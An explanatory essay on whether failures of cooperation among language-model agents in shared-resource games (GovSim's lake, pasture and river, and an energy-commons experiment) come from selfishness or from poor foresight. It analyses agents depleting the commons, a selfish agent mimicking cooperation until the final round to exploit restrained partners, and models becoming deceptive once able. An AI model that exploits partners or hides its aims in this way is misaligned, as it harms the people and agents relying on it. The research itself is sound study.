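# Misreading AI cooperation failures as selfishness when the cause is lack of skill

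## Two explanations for a failure to cooperate

Groups of AI agents that share a resource or a task often end up worse off than they needed to be. The familiar explanation is that the agents were selfish, and each took what it could and left the others to deal with the consequences. A less familiar explanation is that they lacked skill. An agent that is fully willing to cooperate can still fail its group because it does not foresee what its actions lead to, cannot agree with the others on who does what, or predicts its partners badly. Selfishness and lack of skill often produce behavior that looks the same to an observer.

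*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) placed five agents, all running on the same language model, around a simulated lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each agent played a fisherman whose stated goal was a good income over many months. When the agents ran on Llama-2-70B, Meta's 2023 model, they each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake, in all five runs. Seven other models emptied it just as fast. Fish left in the lake would have bred, so if each agent had caught only 10 tons a month, the lake would have refilled every time and each agent would have caught 120 tons over the simulation's twelve months.

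The harvest record is consistent with greed, since each agent took 20 tons, twice the sustainable amount. It is equally consistent with an attempt to share the lake fairly. Twenty tons is a fifth of the 100 available, so an agent that wanted equal shares but didn't consider how many fish had to be left to breed could have taken the same amount.

A cooperation failure is an outcome worse for the group than one its members could have reached together, whatever its cause. The empty lake is an example, because it yielded 20 tons per agent when 120 were available. A cooperative disposition is how willing an agent is to act for a joint benefit, including when it loses something by doing so. To call an agent selfish is to say that this disposition is weak or missing. Cooperative skill means the abilities needed to reach a joint benefit, such as foresight, coordination, communication and predicting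 partners. Willingness here means how the agent would act across a range of situations in which it must give up more or less to help the group, so the term doesn't assume that a language model has feelings.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

How much we can infer about agents' dispositions from a failure to cooperate depends on what they stood to gain from it. Suppose two drivers meet on a road with no rule about which side to drive on. Each cell below lists the payoff to the driver choosing the row, then the payoff to the driver choosing the column.

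| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination problem, because the drivers' interests coincide in every cell of the payoff table. If they collide, selfishness cannot be the reason, since a selfish driver and a selfless one both want to avoid a collision. They collide because they lack a way to settle on one of two equally good options.

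A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −0.5 if the other defects). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0 when they could have had 1. In this game, a failure to cooperate is at least some evidence about disposition, since an agent that understood the payoffs and cared enough about its partner would have cooperated.

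Many situations lie between these two. In the stag hunt, again with the payoffs of Dafoe and colleagues, two hunters who both hunt stag get 1 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag. But a self-interested hunter will hunt stag only if it thinks the chance that its partner will too is above about 55 per cent (where *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) = 0). A hunter that valued both payoffs equally would have a lower threshold, but would still hunt hare if it put the chance below about 27 per cent. So a hunter who hunts hare may be doubtful rather than selfish, and if the doubt was mistaken, the error was in its prediction.

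### The rules of the lake game

The lake is a common-pool resource, a shared stock where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Five agents fish in it, and it starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold.

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none are left.
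2. The simulation reveals what each agent caught, and the agents can then talk freely, whether to share information, bargain or complain.
3. The fish that remain double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and there is nothing more to catch. Otherwise the game lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues call the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons the survival time, and the share of runs that last all 12 months the survival rate. They also built two other versions with the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories on a river.

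The agents know most of this. Their instructions include the lake's capacity, the doubling, a worked example (90 tons, a total catch of 30, 60 tons left, 100 after breeding) and a price of a thousand dollars per ton. The instructions mention "many months" but don't specify a last month or how much the group can safely take.

That quantity is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that does not shrink the stock in the next period. If *h*(*t*) is the stock at the start of month *t* and *g* is the factor by which the remaining fish multiply, the threshold is

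*f*(*t*) = max { *x* : *g* · (*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*) }.

In the lake *g* is 2, so the condition becomes 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, which simplifies to *x* ≤ *h*/2. The group can take up to half of the fish in the lake. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, and the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If the group takes 51 tons, the remaining 49 grow back only to 98.

Small excesses compound quickly if nobody adjusts. If each of the five agents takes 11 tons of fish a month instead of 10, the stock at the start of successive months is 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons. In the fourth month the agents ask for 55 tons from a lake that holds 30, and they empty it. An agent that looks only one month ahead will see a drop from 100 to 90 and may find it tolerable.

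The same arithmetic shows why the lake is a social dilemma. Suppose the group is taking its 50 tons and one agent takes an extra ton. The lake then recovers to only 98 tons, so the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50 to restore it. If the five agents share that cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, the other four are each 0.4 tons behind, and the group has lost a ton overall. The agents also face a coordination problem, because many different divisions of the catch add up to 50 tons. Five well-meaning agents can overshoot if each takes 12 tons, believing the others will take 9 each.

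The discussion comes after the harvest, so the agents make their first catch before any of them has spoken or seen another act. A collapse in month one therefore cannot be retaliation or a broken promise, but either greed or lack of foresight could still explain the Llama-2-70B runs.

### Capabilities and dispositions

Research on cooperation among AI systems worked out the skill explanation first. Dafoe and colleagues, who set out cooperative AI as a research field, divide the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding covers the consequences of one's own actions as well as the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others, so a fisherman can fall short by misjudging either the lake or the other fishermen. They illustrate it with two researchers choosing what to work on. One wants to work on a particular problem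 and would like the other to join. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together, but doesn't know which one the first prefers. The second researcher guesses wrong, and both lose out. Communication would help here, as it does in the stag hunt, where a hunter who announces "stag" has every reason to mean it. Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others can believe. Institutions are the norms, conventions and formal rules that structure what everyone does.

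Dafoe and colleagues deliberately omit willingness from this list. They take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave shaping them to research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its human principal intends.

Even so, the skills on the list are not fully separate from willingness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two entirely selfish players will cooperate if one can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, so the ability to commit can substitute for a cooperative disposition that neither has. More skill also does not always mean more cooperation. When self-interested players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times, and both know the number, those who reason far enough ahead will defect from the start. They will defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round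 before it, and so on back to the first. Players who cannot reason that far ahead may go on cooperating.

After an early experiment with language models, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* that their agents were inclined to cooperate but did not understand how. They put three agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into a game in which apples regrow only near other apples, so a tree that loses its last apple never recovers. They told some groups to be cooperative and some to be selfish, gave others no personality, and ran each condition ten times. The groups told to cooperate earned the least. The researchers attributed this mainly to the agents' reluctance to use a beam that removes another player for five moves, the only way to restrain an overharvester; the models seemed to equate cooperating with not attacking. Agents moved towards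 the last apple on a tree about equally often whatever their instructions, though this measure is rough because it includes cases in which the agent could not see the apple. Being told to cooperate changed how the agents treated one another but apparently did little to protect the trees. The researchers linked the agents' lack of understanding to the four capabilities of Dafoe and colleagues.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat dispositions as something designers may want to instil alongside capabilities, such as an aversion to inequality or a greater concern for future rewards. At the lake, an agent that does not value next year's fish and an agent that cannot predict what will happen to them will both overfish today, but only the first does so because of its disposition. Hammond and colleagues add that dispositions and capabilities may not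 be fully independent. For instance, an agent might become deceptive only after it has become able to deceive reliably.

They also classify failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. They rightly class the lake game as conflict, since each fisherman earns money only from its own catch. But an outcome can count as conflict because of the agents' incentives and still result from bad forecasting. Piatti and colleagues themselves blame most of the collapses on the agents' inability to think through the long-term effects of their catches.

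Perrault and Wilder draw the distinction most directly in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), where cooperation depends on how far agents want to cooperate and how far they have the preconditions for it. An agent may want to cooperate because it values another's success for its own sake, or only because the two happen to share a goal. The preconditions include channels of communication, reputation systems, commitment devices and the ability to predict one's counterpart. They cover more than skill, because some belong to the situation and not to the agent. For example, being persuasive doesn't help a fisherman in the first month, when he can't talk to anyone until the fish are gone. An evaluator ought to rule out this kind of missing opportunity before blaming the agents' skill or willingness.

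Perrault and Wilder also warn that current models do not have very stable dispositions, and that changing how a prompt frames the task or the agent's role can change their behaviour dramatically. A judgment that a model is selfish may therefore not hold under a different prompt.

### What depends on the diagnosis

If agents overfish because they cannot work out the consequences, then better reasoning, a plainly stated limit or a protocol for dividing the catch may be all they need. Rewarding restraint would do little for them, as they may already intend restraint but have miscalculated how much they can safely catch. If they overfish because they give no weight to the others' interests, teaching them fish population dynamics could backfire, since a selfish agent that plans better may exploit its partners better. Such agents need different training, or incentives that reward restraint. *More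 Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that explicit protocols helped models that lacked competence, while small incentives to share helped models that had withheld cooperation.

Knowing the cause also helps predict how an agent will behave in new conditions, which is one of two reasons Perrault and Wilder give for identifying it. In their example, an agent cooperates with a copy of itself. If it does so out of concern for its group, it should continue when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, but if it does so because the two share a goal, it should stop once their interests diverge. Similarly, an agent that emptied the lake because it didn't understand the limit should hold back once it does, whereas a greedy one should hold back only where that serves its own interest. Their other reason is that a specific cause is easier to trace to a specific part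 of training than "cooperative behaviour" in general.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become generally more capable. They think conflict may get worse, however, because it comes from agents' incompatible objectives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Someone who blames every failure to cooperate on selfishness will therefore expect more failures from stronger models, while someone who blames them all on incompetence will expect the problem to go away by itself.

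## What a competent selfish agent would do

One way to test whether greed emptied the lake is to compare the agents with a selfish benchmark, which is what a competent agent that cares only about its own total payoff would do in the same situation. Agents that earn less than this benchmark have hurt themselves as well as their group, which selfishness alone doesn't explain. The benchmark has to specify competence as well as selfishness, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what an agent wants.

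### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about AI systems that try to learn what a human wants by watching the human act, but their argument covers any agent whose rationality is in doubt. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner *p* contains all of the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes, and turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the observed behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

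For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Taking 20 tons from the lake is therefore consistent with wanting income, fairness or even a full lake, if the observer assumes the agent plans badly enough.

Such a planner looks contrived, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they construct three explanations that need little more code than the policy itself:

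- The agent wants nothing, since its reward is always zero, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

At the lake, these three explanations would describe the agents as indifferent to fish, as wanting to catch exactly 20 tons, or as hating to catch 20 tons and doing it anyway. No rival explanation can be much simpler, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. The proof assumes a programming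 language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these three, because it has to record in detail where and how far the agent departs from rationality.

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, since the argument holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

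In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but calling makes sense for either one if she estimates Bob's hand in the corresponding way. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which goal she has, but only if the observer assumes that she then acts sensibly on what she knows.

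People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply assumptions of this kind to language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They suppose that an agent cares about some mix of its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and that it may depart from the best plan by discounting the future, looking only one step ahead on some decisions, repeating its previous action, or choosing with some randomness. They then estimate the preferences and the departures together from choices in three social dilemmas, one of which involves a common-pool resource.

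This joint model predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted in one game still had some predictive value in the others. So at least part of what a simpler analysis would count as preference is better described as imperfect planning. The estimates still depend on what the researchers assume an agent expects of its partner. If an agent takes a lot because it wrongly expects its partner to do the same, a model that assumes its expectations are accurate may classify it as selfish.

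The selfish benchmark is the behaviour that would follow from an assumed goal and an assumed level of competence. If agents behave differently, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### The benchmark at the lake

Piatti and colleagues told every agent to optimise its income in the long run. A selfish agent that followed this instruction well had good reason to prefer the 120 tons it would get if all five held back to the 20 it would get if they emptied the lake at once. But it might have done better still by taking more while the others held back.

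Suppose the other four each take 10 tons every month, whatever happens. If the agent takes 11 tons this month, the group must cut its next catch to 48 tons for the lake to refill. The others take their 40, so the agent gets 8 instead of 10. It gains one ton this month but loses two next month, which is worth it only if it values a ton next month at less than half a ton now.

In the earlier calculation, the agent came out ahead because all five shared the cut. A selfish agent therefore gains from small excesses if its partners will help repair the damage. A competent one would exploit such partners for as long as possible, which requires the lake to survive.

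Emptying the lake calls for a separate calculation, because the agent never has to make good what it took. With the others at 10 tons, it can take the remaining 60 immediately. Or it can take 10 now and 60 next month. If δ is the value it places on a ton next month relative to a ton now, waiting is better when

10 + 60δ > 60, or δ > 5/6.

The comparison is the same every month, so an agent keeps waiting if it values next month at more than five sixths of this one (δ above about 0.83). An agent with δ between one half and five sixths would gain nothing from taking slightly too much and making up for it later, but it would still rather take all 60 tons at once.

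An agent that knows which month is the last can do even better. It takes 10 tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth, for a total of 170. The other four still end with 120 each, because the extra 50 tons would otherwise have stayed in the lake. Until the final month, an observer could not tell this agent from a perfectly cooperative one.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 paper on resource games with unequal power, GPT-4o and GPT-5 workers under a boss didn't take more than their sustainable share until the twelfth and final round, while o4-mini workers did so within the first round or two. A competent selfish agent would also wait until the end to overharvest, though a cooperative agent might do the same if whatever remained then was worthless to everyone. Overharvesting early is hard to defend on selfish grounds unless the workers expected the resource to collapse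 anyway.

The plan that yields 170 tons also depends on having four restrained partners. Suppose instead that all five agents are selfish and know which month is the last. In month twelve, each asks for as much as it can get and receives a fifth of the stock on average. In month eleven, a ton left in the lake would become two, but the agent that left it would get only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons. Each agent therefore takes all it can at once, and together they empty the lake in month eleven. The same reasoning applies to month ten and every month before it, so the lake collapses in month one. Each agent ends with about 20 tons, the same average as in runs where the lake collapsed in the first month.

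This reasoning works only if the agents know which month is the last, and the agents at the lake did not. In an open-ended game, selfish agents can restrain one another by being ready to empty the lake as soon as anyone overharvests. Permanent restraint is then worth 10/(1 − δ) to each agent, against 60 for taking everything now, so restraint is again the better choice when δ is above five sixths. But patient selfish agents could also empty the lake immediately, because no agent gains by holding back alone while the others take everything.

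Some language models also probably don't reason backwards from the end of a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players decide over ten rounds how much of a 20-token allowance to put into a common pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor always loses 0.6. The models contributed more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a fixed one, but they didn't stop contributing in a final round that the instructions pointed out. Teo concludes that they retrieved a response to the general type of game rather than working out the consequences of its last round. When cooperation among models like these collapses early, backward reasoning from the end is unlikely to be the cause.

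In other games, even competent selfish players waste part of the resource. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes a game in which four players each extract up to 30 tokens, and each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X* when the group extracts *X* in total. The group earns most if each player takes 11.5. Selfish players who correctly anticipate one another take 18.4 each, and the group earns about 36 per cent less. Each token is then still worth 0.46, and tokens become worthless only when the group takes 92, or 23 each. Selfishness can explain overuse in this game, but a group that makes the tokens worthless has done worse than competent selfish players would.

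### Greed, fear and error

If an agent at the lake expects the others to take everything they can, its best reply is to do the same. Suppose it expects each of the other four to take 20 tons, leaving 20 that it could take for itself. If it takes only 10, the remaining 10 double to 20, and if the five agents then split those equally, it gets another 4, for a total of 14 instead of 20.

Still, if the agent can talk to the others after the first catch, this justifies a grab only if it is very pessimistic about reaching an agreement. Suppose it leaves the 10 tons and persuades the others to let the lake recover. They all stop fishing for two months while the stock grows from 20 to 80 tons, take 6 tons each in the fourth month, and then take 10 tons each a month for the rest of the year. The agent ends with 96 tons. It gets 14 if persuasion fails and 20 if it grabs, so holding back has the higher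 expected catch if the chance of such an agreement is above about 7 per cent. But if it expects the others to ask for 25 tons each, nothing will be left to negotiate over, and it may as well ask for as much as it can.

An agent acts from greed if it takes more because it gains by doing so even when the others hold back. It acts from fear if it would hold back if its partners did, but expects them to take more. It acts in error if it misjudges the consequences of its action. Greed and fear are both reasons to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, an agent gains nothing by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so an agent that hunts hare must be acting from fear or in error.

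An agent can care a fair amount about the others and still help to empty the lake if it fears that they will do so. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, concludes that cooperation depends on what players believe about each other's altruism and on how well that belief withstands the possibility of being wrong, not on altruism alone. Suppose an agent's partners will empty whatever is left in the lake next month. If the agent leaves one ton, it will grow to two, of which the agent will get 0.4 tons and the others 1.6. The agent will take the ton now unless it values a partner's ton at more than 0.375 of its own.

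In the token game, by contrast, fear is a reason to take less. A selfish player's best reply is to take half of the difference between 92 and the others' total. If it expects the others to take 23 each, it should take 11.5. A player that takes 25 because it expects everyone else to take 25 has made an error, since it would earn more by taking 8.5.

Evidence about an agent's expectations can help separate these explanations. Researchers can ask the agent, before it acts, how much it thinks the others will take and how many fish will be left. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) similarly records a model's choices and its beliefs about the other player's choices in three two-player games. Researchers can also supply the expectation. Teo told agents what the other players contributed on average and recorded the agents' responses, which separates an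 agent's response to a belief from its ability to form an accurate one. The two methods should give different results for each explanation when applied to an agent that helps empty the lake in the first month.

| Explanation | Prediction of the others' catches | Prediction of next month's stock | Request if sure that the others will take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed, with little weight on the future | Could be anything | Accurate | 60 tons |
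| Fear | 20 tons each or more | Accurate | 10 tons |
| Error about how fish breed | Could be anything | Inaccurate | Possibly still 20 tons |

The last column shows why requests are more informative than catches. An impatient, greedy agent that expected the others to show restraint would ask for 60 tons, not 20. But when all five agents ask for too much, the simulation rations the fish, so an agent that asked for 60 tons can receive the same 20 as one that asked for an equal share.

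None of these answers is conclusive. A model's stated prediction may not reflect how it chose its catch, and asking for a forecast may lead it to consider something it would otherwise have ignored. A more drastic way to remove fear is to give one player the whole resource, as some human experiments do.

### The energy-commons experiment

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) directly compared language models with a selfish benchmark. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each managed a user's electricity supply and drew on a shared reserve. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, which left the group 11 kWh short every round. An agent could store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to the reserve, request energy at night, and switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand.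 If the reserve ran out, the user had to buy expensive electricity from the grid.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. Heavy use and deep discharge reduced its capacity. The researchers varied only the refill rate, so that the group's 11 kWh shortfall was below, equal to or above the most the reserve could replace in a round. In the two scarcity conditions, the reserve could replace at most 10 kWh and 9.17 kWh. Even in the harsher condition, the four agents could have closed the initial gap by each switching off less than half a kWh per night.

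The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going until the run ended. They warned that heavy draws would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including that agent. They did not ask the agents to cooperate or to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had drawn, and did not know the run would last 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs in each condition.

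All three models kept the reserve at or very near its most productive level when it could replace what the group needed, but none did so under scarcity. In the harsher condition, the groups' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.04 times the maximum replacement for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.11 times for Grok-4.3 and 1.48 times for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. It effectively ran out in 29 of the 30 runs, on average in round 14.3 for Grok, 17.0 for Gemini and 19.8 for GPT. Of the electricity they had to buy from the grid, each model's groups bought more than 93 per cent in the second half of the run, so the agents suffered the consequences themselves.

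To find out whether a selfish agent would have to do this, the researchers computed two benchmarks under the same physical rules. One maximised the four users' combined service over time. In the other, each agent maximised only its own user's service, given how the others behaved. Both penalised a kWh bought from the grid twice as heavily as a kWh switched off, and weighted each later round by a discount factor γ. At γ = 0.95, where each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before, both benchmarks preserved the reserve in every condition. The selfish benchmark began to deplete it under scarcity only when γ fell to 0.93.

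The models' results resembled selfish benchmarks with even lower discount factors: about 0.90 for Grok, slightly higher for Gemini, and between 0.91 and 0.92 for GPT. So self-interest alone did not require depleting the reserve. The comparison is limited because the benchmarks allow only policies that contribute, request and switch off constant fractions. The selfish benchmark is also an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, and the search that found it does not rule out other equilibria in which the agents drain the reserve.

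### Impatience or poor planning

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behave like impatient optimisers, but they are describing only the path of the reserve and do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. An agent could produce the same path because it cares little about later rounds, or because it cares about them but doesn't foresee what its requests will do. In the model of Abels and colleagues, an agent that gives no weight to the future evaluates its actions exactly as one that can look only one step ahead.

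Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how poor foresight can imitate milder impatience too. Their agent is perfectly patient, but it has to estimate the value of future events from noisy mental simulations, and the noise grows with distance in time. A rational agent relies less on a noisier signal and more on its prior expectation. If that expectation is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay *t*, the agent's average estimate of a future value is the true value multiplied by

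*D*(*t*) = 1/(1 + α*t*),

where α is the variance of the noise for one period divided by the variance of the values themselves. With α = 0.1, the agent responds to an event ten periods away as if it were worth half as much, although it cares about that event as much as about one happening now. Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who hits a large pothole after mistaking it for a small one. Nobody would conclude that the driver didn't care about the future impact.

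Expectations about how long the run will last could have the same effect. The agents knew that the run would end at some point but not when. An agent that thought each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last would weight later rounds as if γ were 0.90, even if it planned perfectly and had no preference for the present. The requests came early, which makes a deliberate grab just before the end unlikely but fits an agent that thinks the run could end at any time. The researchers also suggest that the agents may have only partly understood how the reserve refills, or may have failed to coordinate.

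The instructions asked for continuous service throughout the run, so an agent that heavily discounted later rounds would be departing from its assigned goal. This counts somewhat against a preference for the present as the explanation. There is more direct evidence from a repeat of the harsher scarcity condition with the models set to reason at greater length. Gemini's average shortfall below the most productive reserve level dropped from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent. Gabaix and Laibson's account predicts such a change, because more time to think should improve an agent's forecasts and make it look more patient. Limited planning is therefore the more plausible explanation for Gemini, although longer reasoning might also have changed how it interpreted its goal. GPT and Grok showed no significant change. They may have given less weight to later rounds, or they may have reasoned for longer from the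 same misunderstanding of the reserve.

Showing the agents a forecast of the reserve under their current requests would test this more directly. Agents that had failed to foresee the depletion should then request less, while agents with a strong preference for the present should keep requesting as much as before. Agents that expected the others to drain the reserve might also keep their requests high, so the researchers would have to assure them that the others would hold back.

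## Poor foresight in language models that share a lake

Piatti and colleagues called their lake game GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Their results strongly support their diagnosis of poor foresight for the weakest models, which could not calculate a sustainable catch even when asked to. The diagnosis is harder to establish for models that could calculate one but overharvested anyway.

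### Fish, grass and clean water

The pasture and river versions of the game use the same arithmetic as the lake version. In the pasture version, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of shared grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the river version, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of the water.

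Piatti and colleagues ran 16 models (their text gives the number as fifteen) five times in each version. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The five runs therefore tended to resemble one another and carry less information than five independent trials would. Besides survival time and survival rate, the researchers used four measures:

- Total gain is an agent's catch over the whole run.
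- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, the most it can take in twelve months while keeping the lake full.
- Equality is 100 per cent when all agents catch the same amount. If *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total catch, it equals 1 − Σ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (10 Σ*R*ᵢ), where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of the five agents.
- Over-usage is the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable level.

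Eleven of the 16 models lasted less than two months on average and never reached the end of a run. The other five had these results:

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
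| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

The differences between versions of the scenario are hard to reconcile with a fixed level of greed. GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake and always ruined the pasture, although restraint required the same sacrifice in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to think only about fish, whereas a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass and a factory owner has to relate widgets to water. That doesn't explain why Claude-3 Opus did slightly better with the pasture than with the lake. The cover story may also have changed what a model treated as normal for its role, for instance if it expected factory owners to be more ruthless than shepherds.

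GPT-4o had a perfect survival rate at the lake, but its agents still failed to cooperate well. They caught only 71 tons each on average, when they could have caught 120. Greed cannot be the reason, since every agent would have earned more if all of them had caught more. In one conversation, after a group of GPT-4 agents had caught 49 tons, one agent worried that this was "cutting it close", and another proposed a limit of 40 tons so that more fish could breed. But the 51 tons still in the lake were already enough to refill it to capacity.

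### Four tests of understanding

To find out which abilities mattered, Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 problems each, with the starting stock varying between 10 and 100 units. For example, if the lake holds 60 tons and each of the five fishermen catches 4, the remaining 40 tons double to 80 by the next month. Each could catch up to 6 tons without shrinking the stock. The researchers then compared each model's scores with its average survival time using R², the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for.

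| Test | What the model had to answer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | How many fish there will be next month if each fisherman catches a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How many tons it would catch this month | 0.92 |
| Threshold with an assumption | The most each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, if all catch the same | 0.76 |
| Threshold without the assumption | The same question, without the statement that all catch the same | 0.82 |

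The sustainable action test has the highest R², but it is the weakest evidence of a skill deficit. Its question is almost identical to the one agents answer in the first month of the game, so the correlation mostly shows that a model behaves in the test much as it does in the game. A model that could work out the limit but ignored it would fail both. No model chose a sustainable amount in more than about 30 per cent of these problems, averaged over the three versions.

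The last test is also narrower than Piatti and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a test of forming beliefs about other agents. It measures whether a model assumes equal catches without being told to, not whether it can predict its partners. The only correct answer is an equal share of the sustainable total, so a model that expected its partners to overfish and sensibly gave a lower figure for itself would be marked wrong.

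All four correlations compare models that also differ in size, age and training. A more capable model is likely to be better at arithmetic, at following instructions and at negotiating, and its developer may have trained it more thoroughly to be considerate. Any of these could have lengthened its survival. The fit also depends heavily on the five models that sometimes survived, because the other eleven lasted only one or two months.

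The scores of individual models are more informative. These are percentages of correct answers on the lake problems:

| Model | Next month's stock | Sustainable action | Threshold, equal catches stated | Threshold, not stated | Average months survived at the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 27 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 52 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16 | 4 | 100 | 76 | 1.0 |
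| Qwen-110B | 78 | 45 | 94 | 66 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 53 | 97 | 100 | 12.0 |

Llama-2-70B and Claude-3 Haiku almost never found the sustainable catch, even when they were asked for it directly and told that everyone would catch the same amount. They could hardly have kept to a limit they couldn't calculate, so their overfishing can be explained without greed, although their scores don't prove that they were willing to cooperate.

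Llama-3-70B is harder to explain because it calculated the limit correctly every time when told that catches were equal, yet still emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude-3 Opus did much the same on the river, where it scored 99 and 100 per cent on the two threshold tests but its runs all collapsed in the first month. A greedy agent could produce this pattern, but so could an agent that can calculate the sustainable amount when asked but doesn't calculate it when choosing a catch. The second explanation fits Llama-3-70B better, because the model preserved the lake in all five runs once its prompt stated the limit. A greedy agent would have little reason to change its behaviour when given a limit it could already work out.

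### Silence and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues took the low scores on the sustainable action test as further evidence that agents need to talk to each other to fish sustainably. But conversation cannot explain how GPT-4o got through the first month at the lake, because the agents fish before they talk. The stock varied in the test, while the game always starts with a full 100 tons, so the test may have been harder.

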